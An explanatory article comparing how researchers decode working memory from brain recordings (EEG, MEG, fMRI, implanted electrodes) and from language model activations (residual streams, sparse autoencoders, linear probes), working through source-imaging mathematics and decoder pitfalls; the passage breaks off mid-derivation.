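# Reading working memory in brains and language models: how internal states are decoded and what they reveal about reasoning

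## Working memory, recordings and representations

Working memory is the small set of contents that a person or machine holds ready for use in its current task. Neuroscientists try to read those contents from recordings of the brain, and researchers who study language models try to read something comparable from the numbers a model computes between prompt and reply. Consider the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anyone who works out the answer, Austin, must first identify Texas and keep it in mind while finding its capital, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. A system might also give the same answer without that step if it has encountered Dallas and Austin together often enough to associate them directly. Any difference between the two cases must lie in the internal state, which is the system's physical or numerical condition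 at a given moment. The problem is how much researchers can establish from a recording of that state.

### Working memory in people

Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch gave the psychological idea of working memory its best-known form in 1974. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) recount in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* that the pair began by asking about the purpose of short-term memory, the brief store people use to repeat back a list of digits. They had healthy adults hold irrelevant material in that store while reasoning, reading prose or learning lists of words. A full load interfered moderately with all these tasks, and a load well below a person's memory span hardly interfered at all. If the short-term store were the whole workspace, filling it should have done far more damage. Baddeley and Hitch therefore paired the store, now known as the phonological loop, with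 a "central executive", a control system of limited capacity. Later versions of the model add a sketchpad for visual and spatial material and a buffer that binds different kinds of content together.

The term has since spread well beyond that model. The Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM? e pluribus unum* reports that the psychologist Nelson Cowan found nine definitions in use. Most of the definitions that *Information maintenance in working memory* compares combine keeping a little information available with doing something with it. Limited capacity, maintenance and manipulation are the properties that matter for the Dallas question.

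*Expanded taxonomies of human memory* traces the standard estimate of capacity from George Miller's seven chunks, give or take two, to Cowan's four, give or take one. A chunk is a unit familiar enough to count as a single item. Psychologists still argue over whether the limit is a fixed number of slots or a resource that people spread across items, and Hitch and colleagues don't take a side. Maintenance lasts about 15 to 20 seconds unless a person rehearses. *Short-Term Memory and Long-Term Memory are Still Different* treats manipulation as the mark of working memory, since a passive store would not need the name. Mental arithmetic shows these properties together. To add numbers with several digits, a person has to hold partial results briefly and then use them. According to Hitch and colleagues, carrying or borrowing puts extra load on both the executive and the loop. Texas, in the Dallas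 question, is a similar partial result.

### What plays that part in a language model

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which are blocks of computation with fixed weights. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position. The residual stream is the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to:

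$$h_p^{(\ell+1)} = h_p^{(\ell)} + a_p^{(\ell)} + m_p^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_p^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at position $p$ as it enters layer $\ell$. The term $m$ comes from a small network applied to each position separately, and $a$ comes from attention, which moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. It compares the query at position $p$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

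*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) points out that attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a token's vector soon contains more than the token's identity. For example, the vector above the question mark in the Dallas prompt could contain something about Texas. This makes the residual stream the obvious counterpart to a workspace, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a memory shared by all the layers.

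*Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stored keys and values as the model's working memory. While generating text, a model normally keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and each new query retrieves from this store by similarity of content. The store's capacity depends on the context window, the longest stretch of text the model can take in. But in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream. They deleted the store in six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, recomputed everything, and got the same 30 tokens each time. (In layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent text, rebuilding the keys also requires the position within the window.) A recording of the residual stream at every layer and position therefore captures all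 the information in the stored keys and values. A recording from the last position alone can miss a great deal, since later computation may still use vectors from earlier positions.

Between turns of a conversation, the visible text may be a language model's only memory. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) asked chat models to host the game by silently choosing a word and answering guesses about its letters. Partway through, they split the conversation into branches. In one they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate consistent with the clues so far. A person who had chosen a word would confirm it and reject the rest. Standard chat models failed regardless of scale. The usual chat interface discards a model's private reasoning after each turn, so the next reply starts from the public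 transcript, and keys and values computed from that transcript cannot recover the word. A private notepad that persisted between turns restored consistency. Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no agent confined to the transcript can succeed. The claim looks too strong as stated, since a program hard-wired to play "apple" in every game would stay consistent without revealing the word, but the experimental failure doesn't depend on the proof.

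The comparison with human working memory fails for the direction of processing as well as for Hangman. Theories of the human workspace rely on recurrent activity, in which brain regions keep sending signals back to one another. In a transformer, information passes up through the layers once per token, and the only loop runs through earlier positions and the text itself. The model also has no separate mechanism for clearing or rewriting what its context window contains. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) goes further and calls the window a passive, read-only buffer, but this understates the role of attention, which is selective.

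Working memory limits also arise differently in people and language models, even where the errors look alike. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave 15 open models the N-back task, a standard test in which people see a series of letters and report whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. Median sensitivity, which is zero at chance, fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4. At N = 2, the models wrongly reported a match on 79% of "lures", letters that repeated one position too early or too late, against 4% of other non-matches. People make the same kind of mistake, but they have to retain the letters. The models have the whole sequence in their input throughout, so Gong attributes their limit to how they read items out.

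Counting items gives no better grounds for equating working memory in humans and language models. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) had models read a list of names, each paired with a task, and then asked for one name's task. They recorded the list length at which recall fell halfway from its single-pair level to chance. That length was 3 to 6 pairs for Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, close to the human limit of four, but Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters reached the test's maximum of 24.

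### What the instruments record

A recording is what an instrument captures of an internal state. For a language model, the instrument is a few lines of code. Anyone who has the weights can copy every activation exactly, and a recording loses information when researchers save only some layers and positions. Recordings of a living human brain lose much more information.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp. Williams and Henson (2018), in *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*, explain that the signal sums the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, mostly near the surface of the cortex. EEG tracks changes from one millisecond to the next but locates them only to within centimetres, because the tissue and fluid between neuron and electrode blur the electrical field.

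Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that accompany the same activity. It is as fast as EEG, and tissue blurs magnetic fields less than electrical signals. Estimates of its spatial resolution differ by an order of magnitude. Williams and Henson say a few centimetres, *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping* says millimetres, and *Cross-species neuroscience* says MEG can match fMRI in the cortex. The estimates probably differ partly because of where the activity is, since *Pre-Operative Functional Mapping in Patients with Brain Tumors by fMRI and MEG* reports that resolution varies across the brain and is worst for deep sources.

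Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through the ratio of oxygenated to deoxygenated blood. It covers the whole brain, including deep structures, at a resolution of a few millimetres. Because blood responds slowly, the signal peaks 3 to 6 seconds after the neural activity begins, according to *Brain-computer interface*, and fMRI can only separate events that are at least about a second apart.

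Electrodes implanted on or in the brain record activity with millisecond timing and a resolution of a few cubic millimetres. *Microcognitive science* notes that such recordings come only from patients, mostly people with epilepsy. *A Gaussian Process Model of Human Electrocorticographic Data* explains that safety limits the number of electrodes and clinical needs decide where they go. Most of the brain therefore goes unrecorded in any one patient.

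If someone answers the Dallas question within a second or two, fMRI will tend to merge the activity for "Texas" with the activity for "Austin". EEG and MEG could separate the two in time but would give much less information about where each arose. Implanted electrodes could show both timing and location, but only if one were in the right place.

### From input to claimed reasoning

A statement about how a system reasoned sits at the end of a chain:

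input → internal state → recording → decoded variable → claimed content → claimed reasoning

The input, the question about Dallas, changes the internal state, and an instrument captures part of that state in a recording. A decoder, a function fitted to recover a variable from a recording, then produces a decoded variable, such as the name of a US state. If the name is Texas, an experimenter may claim that the internal state was about Texas. What an internal state is about is called its "content". If Texas is decoded before Austin, the experimenter may also claim that the system reasoned from Texas to Austin.

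Each step can fail separately. For instance, the decoder might pick up traces of the word "Dallas" and output "Texas" because the two always went together in the examples used to fit it. The inference from city to state would then have happened in the decoder. Concluding that a state represents particular content also requires more than correlation. A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses because it carries that information, though philosophers disagree about the exact conditions.

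A decoder estimates a variable from a recording, while an encoding model predicts the recording from features of the input. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to both brains and artificial networks. With $s$ for the recording and $x$ for the features, a decoder computes $\hat{x} = f(s)$ and an encoding model computes $\hat{s} = g(x)$. A decoder can identify the correct state 90% of the time while using only a small part of the recording. An encoding model measures how much of the recording's variation the chosen features explain.

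Both kinds of model need held-out testing, because a flexible function can memorise the data used to fit it. Researchers fit the function on some recordings and score it on others. Williams and Henson call the independence of the two sets vital, since without it the score will be biased above chance. Chance is the score a guesser would get without seeing the recording. For fifty equally common states, chance is 2%, but if half the trials concern Texas, a guesser who always says "Texas" gets 50%. Chance also depends on what else the guesser knows. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, a random pick from the full pool of tasks is right 4% of the time, while a random pick from the four tasks in a four-pair prompt is right 25% of the time.

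A decoder that beats chance on held-out data shows that a system's activity contains some information, but not that the system uses it. Gong fitted a linear decoder to the residual stream to distinguish true matches from lures, using separate sequences for fitting and testing. At N = 2, the decoder at its best layer ranked a random match above a random lure almost every time, while the models' own preference for answering "match" did so only 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. The decoder also correctly classified 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches. The models therefore made little use of this information in their decisions, even though it was present in their activations.

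To find out what information a system uses, researchers intervene by changing an internal state and observing the effects downstream. Gong suspected that the letters of competing items were corrupting the decision, so he removed half of the component that encoded letter identity at every earlier position except the correct one. Sensitivity rose in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, by a median of 0.60, and removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Removing all of the letter information helped less than removing half, which his account of the mechanism doesn't explain. Such selective experiments are possible because anyone with a model's weights can overwrite any of its activations. Gong and colleagues consider this precision an advantage over neuroscience, where researchers often decode information from the brain without a matching intervention to show that the brain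 needed it for the task.

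## Recovering sources from mixed signals

An EEG electrode above the left temple picks up a weighted sum of currents from across the cortex, and nearby electrodes pick up slightly different sums of the same currents. A language model's residual stream is also a sum, to which each layer adds. Researchers can fit a decoder to a mixed signal without separating its sources. But to identify which brain region held a piece of information, or which component of an activation represented Texas, they have to separate them, and many different sets of sources can add up to the same signal.

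### From sources to sensors

Source imaging, the practice of estimating currents inside the head from EEG or MEG, starts from a forward model, which predicts the sensor readings that given currents would produce:

$$x = Ls + n$$

Here $x$ lists the readings of all the sensors at one instant, $s$ lists the strength of the current at each possible source, and $n$ is noise. The matrix $L$, known as the lead field, has a row for each sensor and a column for each source. Each column gives the sensor readings that one unit of current at that source would produce. Researchers usually can't measure $L$, so they compute it from the shape of the person's head, the positions of the sensors and an assumed conductivity for each tissue.

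The sources far outnumber the sensors, because activity could arise almost anywhere in the cortex. Yoshiiwa, Takano and colleagues (2023), in *Group analysis and classification of working memory task conditions*, recorded from 64 electrodes during a version of the N-back task and estimated currents at 10,004 points. For a similar task, Syrjälä, Basti and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding working memory task condition using magnetoencephalography source level long-range phase coupling*, had 248 MEG sensors and 8,004 points. They let the current at each point flow in any direction, which takes three numbers per point, or 24,012 unknowns in total. With one equation per sensor, there are at least 23,764 independent patterns of current $\delta$ for which $L\delta = 0$. Adding any of these patterns to the true sources doesn't change the sensor readings. As He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out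 in *Virtual iEEG from Scalp EEG*, such a pattern can still change the signal at an electrode inside the brain.

Many real sources are also too small or too deep to detect at the scalp. He, Wang and colleagues describe a study in which Tao and colleagues compared scalp and implanted recordings of about 600 epileptic spikes, which are brief bursts of abnormal activity. Spikes involving more than 10 square centimetres of cortex were recognisable at the scalp 90% of the time, compared with 10% for those below that area and zero for those below 6 square centimetres. Averaging helps if the same event happens often. Koessler and colleagues studied 1,949 spikes from deep in the temporal lobe that were individually fainter at the scalp than the background, and averaging revealed a contribution from all nine of the networks that produced them. But they needed the implanted electrodes to time the spikes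 for averaging, and a researcher looking for the moment when someone thinks of Texas has no such marker.

### Choosing among the answers

Two sensors and three sources are enough to show the difficulty:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first sensor picks up sources 1 and 3, and the second picks up sources 2 and 3. Both sensors read 1. Sources 1 and 2 might be active, giving $s = (1,1,0)$, or only source 3 might be, giving $s = (0,0,1)$. Both solutions fit the readings exactly, as does $(1-t,\,1-t,\,t)$ for any value of $t$. To get a single answer, a researcher has to add an assumption about what sources are like, which statisticians call a prior.

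The minimum-norm estimate assumes that the total power is small. It minimises $\|x - Ls\|^2 + \lambda\|s\|^2$, where $\lambda$ sets how much misfit to accept as noise, and the solution is

$$\hat{s} = L^\top (LL^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} x$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the matrix $LL^\top$ has 2s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere, so $(LL^\top)^{-1}x = (1/3, 1/3)$. Multiplying by $L^\top$ gives $\hat{s} = (1/3, 1/3, 2/3)$. Its squared values sum to 2/3, compared with 1 for $(0,0,1)$ and 2 for $(1,1,0)$. A positive $\lambda$ only shrinks the answer, to $(1,1,2)/(3+\lambda)$. Squaring penalizes one large value more than several small ones, so the method spreads activity over every source that could have contributed, which blurs its maps of the brain.

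Suppose the researcher instead assumes that few sources are active and picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. That sum is 4/3 for the minimum-norm answer, 2 for $(1,1,0)$ and 1 for $(0,0,1)$, so the answer is now $(0,0,1)$. It changed only because the prior did. If the truth is $(1,1,0)$, both methods fail. Minimum norm gives its largest value to the silent source, and the sparse method assigns all the activity to it. Checking against the readings would not expose either mistake, because every candidate fits them perfectly.

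A beamformer gets further by using how the readings vary over time. It builds a separate filter for each source, with weights

$$w = \frac{C^{-1}\ell}{\ell^\top C^{-1}\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the source's column of $L$ and $C$ is the covariance of the sensor readings. These weights pass the source's own pattern at full strength while keeping the variance of the output as low as possible, which suppresses everything else. Suppose sources 1 and 2 are active, equally strong and fluctuating independently. The two sensors are then uncorrelated, and apart from noise the filters for sources 1 and 2 recover each signal exactly. (The filter for source 3 still outputs their average, a ghost with half the power.) But if sources 1 and 2 rise and fall together, the sensors carry identical signals, just as they would if source 3 were acting alone, and the beamformer credits source 3. Brain regions that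 cooperate on a task may well be correlated in this way.

Sparse Bayesian methods give each source its own prior variance $\gamma_i$ and estimate these variances from the data. With $\Gamma$ for the diagonal matrix of variances and $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance, the estimate is

$$\hat{s} = \Gamma L^\top (L\Gamma L^\top + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} x$$

If the variances all equal $\gamma$, this is the minimum-norm estimate with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\gamma$. Choosing the variances that make the recording most probable drives most of them to zero, which removes those sources from the estimate. In the example above, only source 3 would remain if there were little noise.

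Researchers can also set the variances partly from outside knowledge. Yoshiiwa and colleagues took theirs from a map for the term "working memory" in Neurosynth, a tool that pools published fMRI results. They used the 100 points where the map was strongest to classify which of two memory tasks a person was doing. Because the same map was applied to both tasks, it can't create a difference between them, but it does influence where a difference appears. Finding the difference in regions already associated with working memory is therefore weak evidence that those regions were responsible.

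Training a neural network on paired scalp and implanted recordings doesn't remove the ambiguity either. He, Wang and colleagues show that the best predictor under squared error is the average of the true signals that go with a given scalp reading. If a reading comes from $(1,1,0)$ half the time and $(0,0,1)$ the other half, that predictor returns $(1/2, 1/2, 1/2)$, a state that never occurs. More training data would bring the network closer to this average, but the network still couldn't determine which state was present.

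### How large the errors are

To measure the error of an estimate, researchers need to know where the activity really arose. In the easiest test, they pass a small current through an electrode already implanted in a patient and measure how far the source estimated from scalp recordings is from that electrode. Mikulan, Russo and colleagues (2020) provide recordings of this kind from seven patients in *Simultaneous human intracerebral stimulation and HD-EEG, ground-truth for source localization methods*. Using that dataset, He, Wang and colleagues report a mean error of 5.4 mm when the best of 4,800 configurations is chosen for each session, and errors of up to about 50 mm across all configurations. Researchers can't choose the best configuration this way in ordinary use, because they don't know the true location of the source.

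EEG source localization is less accurate for deeper sources. Unnwongse, Rampp and colleagues (2023), in *Validating EEG source imaging using intracranial electrical stimulation*, used 37 scalp electrodes and 341 stimulation responses from nine patients. The mean localization error was 14 mm for sources within 10 mm of the inner skull and 23 mm for those deeper than 40 mm.

Natural activity is harder to locate than an injected current. Zauli and colleagues localised averaged epileptic discharges in eight patients using dSPM and eLORETA, two variants of the minimum-norm method. The error was 19 mm with the best settings for each patient and 36 mm across all settings. FAST-IRES, a sparse method, had an error of 18 mm for discharges and 6 mm for seizures, although only 16 of the 36 patients it was tested on had implanted recordings to compare against directly.

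The errors for MEG are similar. *Assessing Strengths and Limitations of Magnetoencephalography Source Imaging With Intracerebral EEG* (Afnan, Fratello and colleagues, 2026) reports on nine patients who had MEG and recordings from implanted electrodes at the same time. The source imaging method, maximum entropy on the mean, starts from a prior guess and changes it only as much as the data require. Its median error for averaged spikes was 15.6 mm. For one spike near the surface, the estimated location was 3.5 mm from the true peak. For another in the parahippocampal cortex, deep in the temporal lobe, it was 28.3 mm away and too close to the surface.

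We can't use these numbers to rank the methods, because the studies differ in patients, events and how freely researchers chose the settings. But Afnan and colleagues cite one comparison in the same 24 children, where fitting a single point source to MEG gave an error of 15.4 mm and dSPM gave 20.7 mm.

Simulations make it easier to compare methods, but they can make the methods look more accurate than they are. In *Sparse Bayesian Learning for EEG Source Localization* (2015), the proposed method always identified the correct brain region out of 67 when the data had a single active region and no noise. *Minimizing the distortions in electrophysiological source imaging of cortical oscillatory activity* warns that errors on real data may be much more severe than idealised simulations suggest. It compares a beamformer, a version of eLORETA and a sparse Bayesian method on EEG simulated from more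 realistic currents, and finds that the sparse Bayesian method distorts the currents least. However, the paper was testing its own method, and the "true" currents were themselves estimated from MEG, so the method has yet to be shown to be better than beamformers.

Blurring also creates false connections, because one real source leaks into the estimates for its neighbours and makes them fluctuate together. Analysts often remove whatever two estimated signals share with no time lag, but this also removes real synchrony. In Afnan and colleagues' resting-state data, the median correlation between connectivity maps from MEG and those from implanted electrodes fell from 0.37 to 0.23 after such a correction. For one corrected measure based on phase, the median correlation was 0.02.

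A decoder can still succeed when the map of sources is distorted. Syrjälä and colleagues used patterns of phase coupling between estimated sources to tell whether someone was doing a 2-back or a 0-back task. Their classifier was 71% accurate, where chance was 50%, and it worked on people it had not been fitted to. This shows that the recordings differed consistently between the tasks, which would be true even if the map had put some of the coupled regions in the wrong place, because they used the same lead field and inverse method for both tasks.

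### Superposition in language models

Activations come without a skull or sensor noise, but they may still be mixtures. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the word "feature" for a structure in activation space, often a single direction, that predicts a concept and influences how the concept shows up in the model's behaviour. If features are directions that add together, an activation $h$ with $d$ numbers is approximately

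$$h \approx Dz$$

where each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature and $z$ says how strongly each feature is present. This has the same form as the forward model, with $D$ in the place of the lead field and $z$ in the place of the sources.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents far more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, but they can be nearly so, and features interfere little as long as only a few are active at once. The hypothesis would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues caution that the hypothesis remains unproven for large language models, since neurons can respond this way even when there are enough dimensions for every feature.

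If superposition holds, $h = Dz$ has many solutions for the same reason as $x = Ls$. It is also harder to solve in one respect. Neuroscientists can approximate $L$ from physics and anatomy, but language model researchers have no outside source for $D$, so they have to learn the dictionary $D$ and the coefficients $z$ together from the activations.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does this:

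$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$$

The encoder turns the activation into a list $z$, typically 2 to 16 times as long as $h$. The function $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ serve as the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average, over a large body of text, of

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

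The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second is the sum of absolute values that picked $(0,0,1)$ earlier. Training also fixes the length of each column at one. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by making $z$ smaller and the columns longer, without changing its output.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. When one feature is present alone at strength $a$, the loss is lowest when the estimate is $a - \lambda/2$. Newer versions avoid this shrinkage. TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature.

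Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in the loss favors directions that people can understand. After training, researchers name the features, usually based on the inputs that activate them most. A natural language autoencoder instead describes the activation in English, without using a dictionary.

### Missing and unstable features

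The sparsity penalty can keep a feature inactive even when the concept it represents is present. Suppose the first direction in the earlier example represents "starts with S", the second represents everything else the model holds about the word "short", and the third represents "short" as a whole. The activation for "short" is $(1,1)$, and the penalty is lowest when the third feature is used alone. (Scaling the third column to length one raises its penalty from 1 to 1.41, still below the 2 for the first two features together.) The "starts with S" feature is then inactive on a word that starts with S. Barez and colleagues give this same example and call the problem feature absorption. Anyone who used that feature as a detector would wrongly conclude that the information was absent. Researchers can catch the error by fitting a probe for the concept and looking for inputs where the probe detects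 it but the feature is inactive.

A dictionary can have other flaws. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50% of the entries almost never activate. In a larger dictionary, one feature for "bank" may split into "investment bank" and "river bank", so the concepts it contains depend partly on the size the researcher chose.

Whatever the dictionary leaves out can also affect the model's predictions. Barez and colleagues describe a test with cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of the small networks inside each layer. When researchers replaced all those networks in an 18-layer model with the sparse reconstruction, the model's top prediction matched the original on only about half of the prompts.

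Retraining the autoencoder also changes its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found that features varied between seeds in three language models and several kinds of autoencoder, though they varied less with the absolute-value penalty than with TopK.

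The criterion for calling two features the same is partly a convention. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), following Paulo and Belrose, matches the features of two dictionaries once by encoder and once by decoder. It counts a pair as shared if both matchings agree and the cosine similarity exceeds 0.7 in both. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The 30% figure is low given how lenient this threshold is.

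Good performance doesn't establish which dictionary is right, as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with versions that keep part of the network at its random starting values. On a test that predicts a concept from five features at once, the partly random versions came within 3 to 8% of the trained ones. A version whose dictionary could move only slightly from its random start reconstructed activations about as well as a fully trained autoencoder. High scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that training has found the directions the model uses.

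The best defence of autoencoders is that the instability of their features may matter little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms. In a synthetic model where the researchers knew the true features, some of these occupied a plane or another small subspace rather than a single direction. Different runs found the same subspace but divided it along different axes.

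That reply supports claims about a subspace more than claims about a named feature within it. A feature with a small average effect can still be important, because a feature that is active on very few words contributes little to any average over ordinary text. This matters for reading working memory because an intermediate result in a particular problem could easily correspond to a rare feature. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, take the same evidence as a reason to treat the choice of unit, whether feature or subspace, as a hypothesis to test.

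Barez and colleagues explain that classical theory guarantees a dictionary can be recovered when its directions are close enough to perpendicular, which is unlikely for the correlated concepts in a language model. Researchers have recently tried to create this condition by fine-tuning the model together with its autoencoder and forcing the dictionary's directions apart. This may produce models that are easier to read, but it doesn't show which dictionary was right for the original model, because fine-tuning changes the model.

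Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders with better sparsity and reconstruction scores don't reliably give better results on practical tasks. They consider a probe or another supervised method more direct when the concept is already known. The case for sparse autoencoders is strongest in exploration, where researchers have no labelled examples because they don't yet know what to look for. Paulo and Belrose themselves regard the features as a useful way to divide up activations, as long as no one mistakes them for a complete list of what the model uses.

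Researchers can still test whether a feature found this way has a causal effect. They can remove it and see whether its associated concept disappears from the model's answers, activate it alone and see whether the concept appears, and check that nothing unrelated changes. If the feature passes these tests, the causal result holds for that direction in that model, even if another training run would have divided the same activations differently.

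## Trained decoders and what can fool them

Researchers who already know what they are looking for can label recordings by content and train a decoder to tell the labels apart, without learning a dictionary of features. Most claims about the contents of human working memory rest on decoders trained this way, as do many claims about language models. But a decoder will use any difference between the labelled groups, including differences that have nothing to do with memory.

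### A linear decoder, step by step

Suppose a person remembers a grating, a patch of parallel stripes, that tilts left on some trials and right on others. Each trial yields a vector $x$ with one number per channel, where a channel is an electrode, an MEG sensor or a voxel (the small block of tissue that fMRI measures as a unit). It also has a label, $y = +1$ for right and $y = -1$ for left. A linear decoder computes the score

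$$w^\top x + b$$

and answers "right" if the score is positive. The weight vector $w$ has one entry per channel, and $b$ is an offset. Recordings that score exactly zero make up the decision boundary, which is a straight line if there are two channels and a flat surface if there are more.

Training means choosing $w$ and $b$ from labelled trials. One standard method, linear discriminant analysis, uses

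$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average recordings for the two labels and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the recordings within a label. The difference of averages favours channels that respond differently to the two tilts, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ adjusts the weights to cancel noise that the channels share. Support vector machines choose $w$ by a different rule, looking for the boundary with the widest margin, but the boundary is just as flat.

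Researchers often use cross-validation to test a decoder on held-out data. In the threefold version, they split the trials into three groups, train the decoder on two and test it on the third, and repeat this until each group has served as the test set. They then compare the average accuracy with chance, often by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure thousands of times. This shows how often an accuracy that high would arise if the recordings had no connection to the labels.

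The same procedure produces a probe when $x$ is a language model's activation instead of a brain recording. The labels might be the US states that a set of prompts require the model to identify. Gong's decoder, which distinguished true matches from lures in the N-back task, was a probe.

### Reading a remembered orientation

In *Decoding reveals the contents of visual working memory in early visual areas*, Harrison and Tong (2009) used fMRI to decode which of two gratings a person was remembering. On each trial, participants saw both gratings, one after the other and at nearly right angles, and were then cued to remember one for 11 seconds. A lingering response to what they had seen therefore could not by itself reveal which grating they were remembering. The decoder identified the remembered grating from activity patterns in visual areas V1 to V4 more than 80% of the time, where chance was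 50%. It succeeded even in participants whose overall activity in these areas had fallen to baseline. The activity patterns during memory also resembled those evoked by gratings that people saw but ignored.

Deliberate mental imagery may contribute to the signal the decoder picked up, but it can't be the only source. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* reports a comparable amount of decodable information in people with weak or absent imagery.

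EEG gives a much weaker signal. Bae and Luck (2018), in *Dissociable Decoding of Spatial Attention and Working Memory from EEG Oscillations*, recorded from 27 scalp electrodes while 16 students remembered the orientation of a teardrop shape. The teardrop appeared for 200 milliseconds in one of 16 orientations, and after a 1.3-second delay the student rotated a second teardrop to match. Each orientation had 40 trials, and because single trials are noisy, Bae and Luck averaged them in groups of 13 before decoding. For each moment, they trained 16 support vector machines, each separating one orientation from the other 15, and combined the outputs into a single guess. Chance was 1 in 16, or 6.25%. ERP Info's *Decoding the contents of working memory from scalp EEG/ERP signals*, a post about the study, puts accuracy at about 50% above chance, which would be roughly 9% correct.

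Bae and Luck separately decoded the EEG's slowly changing sustained voltages and the power of its alpha oscillations, which repeat 8 to 12 times a second. Both carried information about the teardrop's orientation for most of the delay. But the teardrop was always in the centre of the screen, so a student could have done the task by attending to the spot where its tip had been. The decoding results would look the same whether the decoder tracked attention to that spot or a remembered orientation.

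Bae and Luck's second experiment therefore varied the location of the tip independently of the orientation. Decoders could still read the location from alpha power, but their accuracy for orientation stayed within one percentage point of chance. They could read both from sustained voltages. In a stricter test, Bae and Luck trained the orientation decoder on teardrops from three quadrants of the screen and tested it on the fourth. Accuracy was again above chance with sustained voltages, in 14 of the 16 participants, but not with alpha power.

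This quadrant test is stronger evidence than the moment-by-moment curves. Bae and Luck simulated a decoder that guessed independently at each moment, then smoothed its results slightly, to estimate how long a run of above-chance moments could last by chance. Real EEG noise changes slowly, so chance runs would probably last longer than the simulation suggests. The quadrant test avoids this problem because it uses a single average over the whole delay.

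The conclusion that alpha power reflects only location is less certain. *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent* reanalyses another group's recordings and finds that alpha power tracks remembered orientations. The experiment behind those recordings may not have separated orientation from location as carefully as Bae and Luck's second experiment did, which could explain the disagreement.

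### Weights do not show where a signal is

It is tempting to look at a successful decoder's weights and conclude that the most heavily weighted channels contain the memory. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this is a mistake. Suppose there are two channels:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

where $s$ is the signal of interest and $n$ is interference, such as the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$. Its weights are $(1, -1)$, equal in size, although the second channel contains nothing about $s$.

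A decoder can even give the uninformative channel the larger weight. Haufe and colleagues give an example in which the first channel alone correlates with the label at 0.83 and the second at 0.04, effectively zero. The best linear decoder raises the correlation to 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. A surgeon who used such weights to locate a function could cut in the wrong place.

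Their correction converts the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the decoded signal appears in each channel. For a decoder with output $\hat{s} = w^\top x$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the recordings. Each entry of $\Sigma_x w$ is the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output. If $s$ and $n$ are independent, with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$, the two-channel example gives

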